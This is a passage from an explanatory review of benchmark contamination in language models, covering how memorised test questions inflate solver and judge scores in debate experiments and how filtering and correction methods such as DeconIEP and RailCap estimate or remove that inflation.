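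In another experiment, they trained four existing reasoning models on the questions as the last stage of training. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, and the detector that had worked best before now scored only 52–66%. They compared each model before and after this stage, without a clean copy, so part of the rise may come from the extra training. The models became more confident about both the seen and unseen halves of the questions, which leaves a detector little to distinguish them by. This fits the MuSR results.

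Further training can reduce the benefit of contamination. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination, and fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. The timing and amount of exposure probably matter. A reward model usually trains on its labelled pairs in the last stage, so there would be little further training to weaken their effect before a test.

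In the reasoning study, Wang and colleagues planted the questions only in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the solver was rewarded for answers it wrote itself and never saw a reference solution. After clean fine-tuning, this gave Qwen an average of 39.7%, against 40.5% with clean questions. As with the reward models in the Skywork case, seeing the questions without the benchmark's own answers didn't noticeably raise the score. The stage was short, though, and Llama scored 2.2 points higher with the planted questions.

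### A contaminated model as debater and judge

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) tested whether a solver's memory of the questions also helps it in a debate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 test questions from MMLU-Pro, which raised its accuracy on them from 50% to 82%. They then had it debate other models on the same questions. One debater defended the official answer, and the other had to find and defend an alternative. GPT-4o judged the transcript without knowing which answer was official.

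The fine-tuned model won 46% of its debates against the original Llama, where equal skill would give 50%. It won 16% against the much stronger DeepSeek V3, compared with 17% for the original. Cao and Zhao conclude that fine-tuning improved the model's memory but not its understanding, and that debate can expose this.

Each pair of models held only 100 debates, so 46% is well within the range that chance would produce for equal opponents. Cao and Zhao emphasise that the model got worse at arguing against the official answer to DeepSeek V3, but its wins fell only from 6 to 3 in 50 debates. The format also removes most of the benefit of memory, because the defender receives the correct answer in its prompt, and remembering that answer may even handicap the other debater. The experiment supports only the conclusion that 32 points of inflation as a solver brought no visible benefit as a debater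 under these rules.

Cao and Zhao also used the contaminated Llama as a judge, which makes this a rare case of researchers planting questions in a judge on purpose. It judged 600 debates among four other models on the same 50 questions and ranked the debaters in the same order as most of the other judges. But they report only how many debates each debater won:

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
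|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contaminated | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

Every debater defended the official answer in half of its 300 debates, so a judge that remembered all the answers and always voted for the correct one would give each debater 150 wins. Mistral 7B gave each debater almost exactly that many because it failed to give its verdicts in the required format, and the program counted each failure as a win for the official answer. A judge that always voted correctly and one that never gave a valid verdict would therefore have the same win counts in this table.

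If the contaminated Llama had voted from memory more often than the original, the debaters' win totals should have moved towards 150. But the gap between the first- and last-placed debaters grew from 40 wins to 52. This is weak evidence that the contaminated model didn't use its memory. The instructions may explain why, since they told the judge to assess only which side argued better, not to work out the correct answer. Cao and Zhao don't report the share of debates won by the side with the official answer, which would have measured the judge's accuracy directly, and they didn't run a recall probe on the model.

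Nobody appears to have deliberately added benchmark questions to a judge's training data and then measured both a proxy and the judge's accuracy. The Skywork retraining has both measurements, but the contamination was accidental and early stopping confounds the comparison. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* compared judges' accuracy on questions inside and outside their training data, but it did this to measure how well judges perform on new questions, not to test a proxy.

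For such an experiment, researchers could take a model with public training data and train several copies of it as judges. They would train one copy on no benchmark data, another on only the questions, a third on the questions with their answers, and a fourth on the benchmark's labelled pairs, adding unrelated examples of similar quality to keep the datasets the same size. They would then run the same probes on every copy and measure its accuracy in direct answering, consultancy and debate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73% would require about 3,500 items per copy if each copy judged a separate sample, and fewer if all the copies judged the same items.

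## Removing flagged questions and estimating accuracy again

Most researchers use a judge that someone else trained, so they can't train a second copy without the benchmark questions. Instead, they can run a proxy over the benchmark, remove the flagged questions and score the judge on the rest. The drop in accuracy is an estimate of inflation, which can be too small or too large depending on which questions the proxy misclassifies.

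### An imperfect filter

Suppose a judge has seen 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 two-choice questions. It gets 95% of the seen questions and 60% of the unseen ones right, or 67% overall. If the seen questions are no easier than the rest, inflation is 7 points. A proxy flags 70% of the seen questions (its *catch rate*) and wrongly flags 20% of the unseen ones. That makes 140 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so only 47% of the 300 flagged questions were seen. The other 60 seen questions remain among the 700 that the filter keeps.

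If the wrong flags are random, the judge gets 57 of the 60 remaining seen questions and 384 of the 640 remaining unseen ones right. Its filtered score is 441 out of 700, or 63%, so the estimated inflation is 4 points instead of 7.

Wrong flags may well not fall at random. A recall probe, for example, tends to flag questions with guessable wording, and those may also be easy to answer. If the judge gets 85% of the wrongly flagged questions right, removing them costs it 136 correct verdicts that owe nothing to memory. Its filtered score is then 57.3%, and inflation looks like nearly 10 points. The estimate depends heavily on this one number:

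| Judge's accuracy on the wrongly flagged questions | Filtered score | Apparent inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (hard questions) | 67.6% | −0.6 points |
| 60% (random) | 63.0% | 4.0 |
| 73% | 60.0% | 7.0 |
| 85% (easy questions) | 57.3% | 9.7 |

In the third row, the researcher gets the right answer by luck, because the seen questions left in the benchmark exactly offset the easy ones removed. In the first row, contamination seems to have had no effect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (the GPT-3 paper, 2020) acknowledges this risk for solvers, warning that memory may inflate a score while an easier clean subset hides the inflation. LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, overlapped substantially with the training data, yet the model scored within 0.5% of its full-set result on the clean subset.

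Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, derived a general formula for the filtered score. With $m$, $s$ and $u$ as in the mixture formula, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of unseen questions wrongly flagged, it is

$$A_{\text{kept}} = \frac{(1-m)(1-f)\,u + m(1-c)\,s}{(1-m)(1-f) + m(1-c)}$$

Chai and colleagues conclude that filtering fails under moderate contamination because no detector catches every seen question, but their own numbers are less discouraging. The Min-K% detector missed about 14% of the seen questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If half of the benchmark had been seen, and accuracy were 90% on seen questions and 50% on unseen ones, as in their illustration, removing the flagged questions would cut inflation from 20 points to about 5. The formula assumes that the kept questions are representative of the seen and unseen groups. Chai and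 colleagues also warn that they may not be, which is a more serious problem than the detector's misses.

Removing every question a model has seen can still leave its accuracy inflated. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024), solvers trained on half of each benchmark also scored higher on the other half, except on MMLU. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same with MuSR, where removing every seen question would have removed almost none of the inflation.

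### Choosing the filter that finds the most

A researcher also has to decide how much overlap is enough to flag a question. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) define the *estimated performance gain* as the drop in score from the full benchmark to the unflagged questions. They prefer the overlap metric and threshold that make this gain largest relative to its standard error, because a low threshold flags many questions for harmless stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in arithmetic problems. These false alarms can hide a real effect.

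Singh and colleagues tested four text-overlap metrics on 13 benchmarks and seven solvers. The best metric overall used only the longest stretch of text that a question shared with the training data. With it, they found a significant gain on ten of the benchmarks. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains reached 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They conclude that developers have often underestimated the effect of contamination.

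Some of these estimates may be too high, because the selection rule favours filters that flag easy questions. In the example above, the filter with random errors produces a gain of 4 points, about 2.3 standard errors. The filter that wrongly flags easy questions catches the same number of seen questions and makes the same number of mistakes, but its gain is 9.7 points, or 5.5 standard errors. The rule would choose the second filter, although its estimate is almost as far from the true 7 points as the first filter's (2.7 points too high, compared with 3 points too low). Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and say that their method suits only metrics that are already likely to detect contamination. This restriction helps, but even such a metric can flag easy questions more often than hard ones.

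*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this approach for its Llama 3 models, choosing for each benchmark the threshold that gave the largest significant gain. Even so, Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found almost no effect on the score. As with *IronLLM*, the solvers may have forgotten the questions or not needed to remember them. The flagged questions may also have been harder than the rest, as in the first row of the table.

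Comparing flagged with unflagged questions has the same weakness. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) made this comparison for over 20 solvers and found that contamination did not always help. Most solvers scored highest on questions that were online together with their answers, which the report presents as proof that such leaks distort evaluation. But questions that people often publish with their answers may concern better-known facts.

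*BenchMarker* (2026) checked its contamination detector against human labels. The detector has GPT-5 read Google search results for each question. People had also marked 86% of the flagged questions as contaminated, far better than the 47% in the example, but the detector missed many others they had marked. Solvers tended to score higher on the flagged questions. The human labels record whether a question is on the web, so the detector's error rates could be much worse when it is used to identify questions a particular judge has seen.

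### Dropping every question the judge gets right

To ensure that the judge needs the debate, a researcher might remove every question it answers correctly alone. In the example, this removes 190 of the 200 seen questions, a catch rate of 95%. It also removes 480 unseen questions, on which the judge's accuracy is 100% by definition. This is the most extreme form of selection by difficulty. The judge's direct-answering score on the remaining 330 questions is zero, so its inflation appears to be 67 points.

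The removal affects a comparison with debate just as much. Suppose a debate corrects 160 of the judge's 320 wrong verdicts on unseen questions, makes 80 of its 480 right ones wrong, and leaves its verdicts on seen questions unchanged. Debate then raises accuracy on unseen questions from 60% to 70%. But the removal drops the questions where debate made a right verdict wrong and keeps those where it corrected a wrong one. On the remaining questions, the judge scores 0% alone and 48% after a debate, so a benefit of 10 points appears to be 48 points.

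Debate can even appear to help a judge that ignores it. A judge that guesses on every two-choice question gets about half of them right. If the researcher removes the questions it got right and asks the others again after a debate, the judge will guess about half of those correctly. Debate will seem to have raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to about 50%. Repeating the direct-answering test on them would reveal the error, because that score would also rise to about 50%.

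Repeating the test doesn't restore the removed questions on which a debate could do harm. Such harm was common in Elasky and Nakasako's coding experiments. Khan and colleagues selected hard questions by human annotators' accuracy instead of the judge's verdicts. This still changes the mix of questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge starts with a low score.

### Correcting the model's answers

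Some methods keep every question and correct the score. The simplest, the zero-credit score, counts every flagged question as wrong. Other methods change how the model produces its answers, to try to suppress recall of memorized answers without reducing the model's skill.

DeconIEP, a method from Chai and colleagues, changes the model's input without changing the question's text. A language model first converts each token of a question into a list of numbers, and DeconIEP adds a small amount to each number, at most 0.001 in the main experiments. A small separate network chooses the amounts. The researchers train that network on 400 other questions from the same benchmark to bring the contaminated model's output probabilities close to those of a *reference model*, which is usually an earlier version of the same model from before the fine-tuning that introduced the test questions.

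To test this, they fine-tuned three solvers on general instructions mixed with three copies of each leaked question, and trained clean copies on the same amount of data without the leaks. Accuracy on the leaked questions was:

| Solver and benchmark | Clean copy | Contaminated copy | Contaminated copy with DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
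| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |

The correction removes much of the inflation, but between 0.7 and 24.6 points remain. A researcher who applies DeconIEP to a real model has no clean copy, and so can't tell which row the model resembles. Choosing the correction's strength is equally difficult, because without a clean copy the researcher can measure the accuracy lost on an unseen benchmark but not the inflation that remains. For Llama 3 on MMLU, tripling the permitted change reduced the remaining inflation from 16.5 points to 3.4, but increased the accuracy lost on an unseen benchmark from 4.1 points to 7.0.

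The reference model needn't be perfectly clean, since results were largely stable when up to 30% of the test questions had leaked into it. A more basic problem is that the method trains the model to match its earlier version on this benchmark, whatever caused the two to differ. If fine-tuning had also taught the model some anatomy, the correction might remove that knowledge too. The experiments would not have revealed this, because the clean copies were fine-tuned only on general instructions, and Chai and colleagues measured side effects on a different benchmark.

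This matters more for judges, which the DeconIEP experiments did not include. A judge's earlier version is often a general language model without its training in judging, so making the judge imitate that version could erase its judging skill along with its memory of the questions. DeconIEP also needs access to the model's internal inputs, which rules out most closed judges.

### When opposite errors cancel

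Chai and colleagues consider a correction successful if the corrected model's average accuracy is close to the clean model's, but two models can have the same average and disagree on many questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* makes this criticism of rewritten benchmarks, and compares right and wrong answers question by question. It tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark on solvers, and none resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged questions on every one of the five benchmarks. Some updates also changed the meaning of a question. One turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

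*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the criticism to methods that change how a model answers. Suppose a clean solver would get each of two questions right in 60% of attempts. After a correction, the contaminated solver gets the first right in 30% of attempts and the second in 90%. Its average is also 60%, even though the correction lowered accuracy too much on the first question and not enough on the second.

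They therefore sample 50 responses to each question from both the corrected and the clean model. The difference on question $q$ is

$$\Delta(q) = p_{\text{corrected}}(q) - p_{\text{clean}}(q)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct responses. The usual measure averages these differences and then drops the sign, so positive and negative errors cancel. Hou and colleagues drop the signs first. They then sort the questions into groups by the clean model's success rate, average within each group and average the groups. The grouping matters because a weak solver fails most questions. Without it, a "correction" that made the solver fail everything would be close to the clean model on most questions and get a good score.

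For a Llama 2 solver that had trained on half of GSM8K's test questions, the results were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Correction | Inflation left in place | Accuracy wrongly removed | Gap between averages | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 points | 2.8 points | 32.4 points | 32.6 points |
| LNE-blocking | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 29.3 |
| Shortcut neurons | 20.9 | 3.1 | 17.8 | 24.8 |
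| RailCap | 12.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| Failing every question | 0 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

LNE-blocking, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, looks almost perfect when judged by its average but barely better than no correction when judged by the grouped score. It estimates how contaminated each question is and adjusts its intervention to match, so wrong estimates cause errors in both directions.

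Hou and colleagues propose a new method, RailCap. It first records the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. On seen questions, the model's random samples tend to follow that response closely. Whenever a sample's last four tokens match a stretch of the recorded response, RailCap lowers the probability of the response's next token to that of the runner-up, so the sample can more easily diverge. RailCap had the best grouped score in all six of their tests, but in this one it still left well over half of the original error.

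Errors that cancel don't distort a single average, but they can still distort a comparison of debate with direct answering, because they may cancel under one protocol and not the other. Hou and colleagues tested only solvers on arithmetic, and their score requires a clean copy of the model. Researchers can therefore use it to compare correction methods in the laboratory, but not to check the correction of a particular closed judge.

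### A procedure for debate experiments

None of these methods by itself gives a reliable corrected score for a judge. But researchers can learn a good deal from a filter if they know its error rates and measure its bias towards easy questions. The following procedure combines published practices with some steps that nobody seems to have tested on judges.

The researcher should choose the proxy and its threshold before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. Singh and colleagues instead recommend choosing the threshold afterwards, which is reasonable for finding out whether contamination matters at all but tends to exaggerate how much it matters. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) support deciding in advance in a related case, asking researchers who test a model on altered questions to decide on the alterations before scoring.

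The next step is to measure the proxy's error rates on planted questions. The researcher trains a copy of the judge, or of a similar open model, on some new questions, holds back others like them, and counts how many of each the proxy flags. Experimenters have often planted questions in solvers, but using the resulting error rates to correct a judge's score is an inference from the filter formula. If the share of all questions flagged is $\phi$, and the catches and wrong flags are both random, a little algebra gives

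$$\text{inflation} = (A - A_{\text{kept}}) \times \frac{1-\phi}{c-\phi}$$

In the example, $\phi$ is 0.30 and $c$ is 0.70, so the multiplier is 1.75. Multiplying the observed drop of 4 points by 1.75 gives the true 7 points. The formula doesn't include the rate of wrong flags because that rate already affects $\phi$. Planted questions are probably easier to catch than questions that appeared once in the judge's pretraining data. If so, the measured catch rate is too high and the inflation estimate is too low.

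If the wrongly flagged questions are easy, the formula enlarges the error, turning the drop of 9.7 points into 17. The researcher therefore needs to measure difficulty with models that can't have seen the questions, such as models trained before the benchmark's release. Suppose one of these is as skilled as the judge would be without exposure. It scores 60% on the whole benchmark and 54.3% on the unflagged questions, a drop of 5.7 points that can't come from memory. Subtracting this from 9.7 leaves 4 points, and the multiplier again gives 7. The researcher can instead pair each flagged question with an unflagged one that the older models find equally hard, and compare the judge's accuracy on the two sets.

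Haimes and colleagues used older models in a similar way to check that their new TruthfulQA questions were as hard as the old ones. Applying this check to flagged questions is an inference, and it has the same weakness, because results from weaker models can fail to reveal differences in difficulty that affect the judge's accuracy.

The researcher then reports every protocol on the full benchmark and on both the flagged and the unflagged questions. Suppose that debate raises accuracy on unseen questions from 60% to 70%, the judge gets 95% of seen questions right either way, and wrong flags are random:

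| Protocol | All questions | Flagged | Unflagged | Estimated inflation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 67.0% | 76.3% | 63.0% | 7.0 points | 60.0% |
| Debate | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 5.0 points | 70.0% |

The benefit of debate is 5.3 points on the flagged questions, 9.1 on the unflagged ones and 10 after the correction. Without the difficulty check, a reader could argue that debate helps less on the flagged questions because they are easy and leave less room for improvement. Published studies such as *BenchMarker* report solvers' accuracy separately on flagged and unflagged questions, but they don't report this split for different judging protocols.

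The corrected scores should be reported with bounds. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the inflation of direct answering is between 5.6 and 9.3 points. The corrected benefit of debate varies much less, from 9.6 to 10.7 points. With 1,000 questions, chance adds a margin of error of about 3 points to the 7-point estimate of direct answering's inflation. If the two protocols' scores are treated as independent, the 2-point difference between their inflation estimates has a margin of about 4 points, so the experiment could not show that memory affected them differently.

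Another bound can be calculated without a catch rate. Giving the flagged questions no credit would make the direct-answering score 44.1%, which is too harsh on two-choice questions because a judge can guess half of them correctly. Giving them 50% credit yields 59.1%, so exposure to them raised the score by at most 7.9 points, unless the judge would otherwise have done worse than chance on them. Adapting the bound to judges is also an inference, and it doesn't cover seen questions that the proxy missed.

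A researcher may have no credible catch rate for a closed judge. Angulo and colleagues offer a reporting form in which "unknown" is a valid answer about contamination. The form also covers answers that a model finds during the test, for instance by searching the web, which no search of training data would detect. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, and none of the 41 model reports and evaluation papers they audited addressed all five. Two people coding the same documents often disagreed, mostly about when an item applied. Researchers running a debate study with a closed judge can still publish the scores on both sets of questions and the 50%-credit bound, and enter "unknown" for the share of questions seen.
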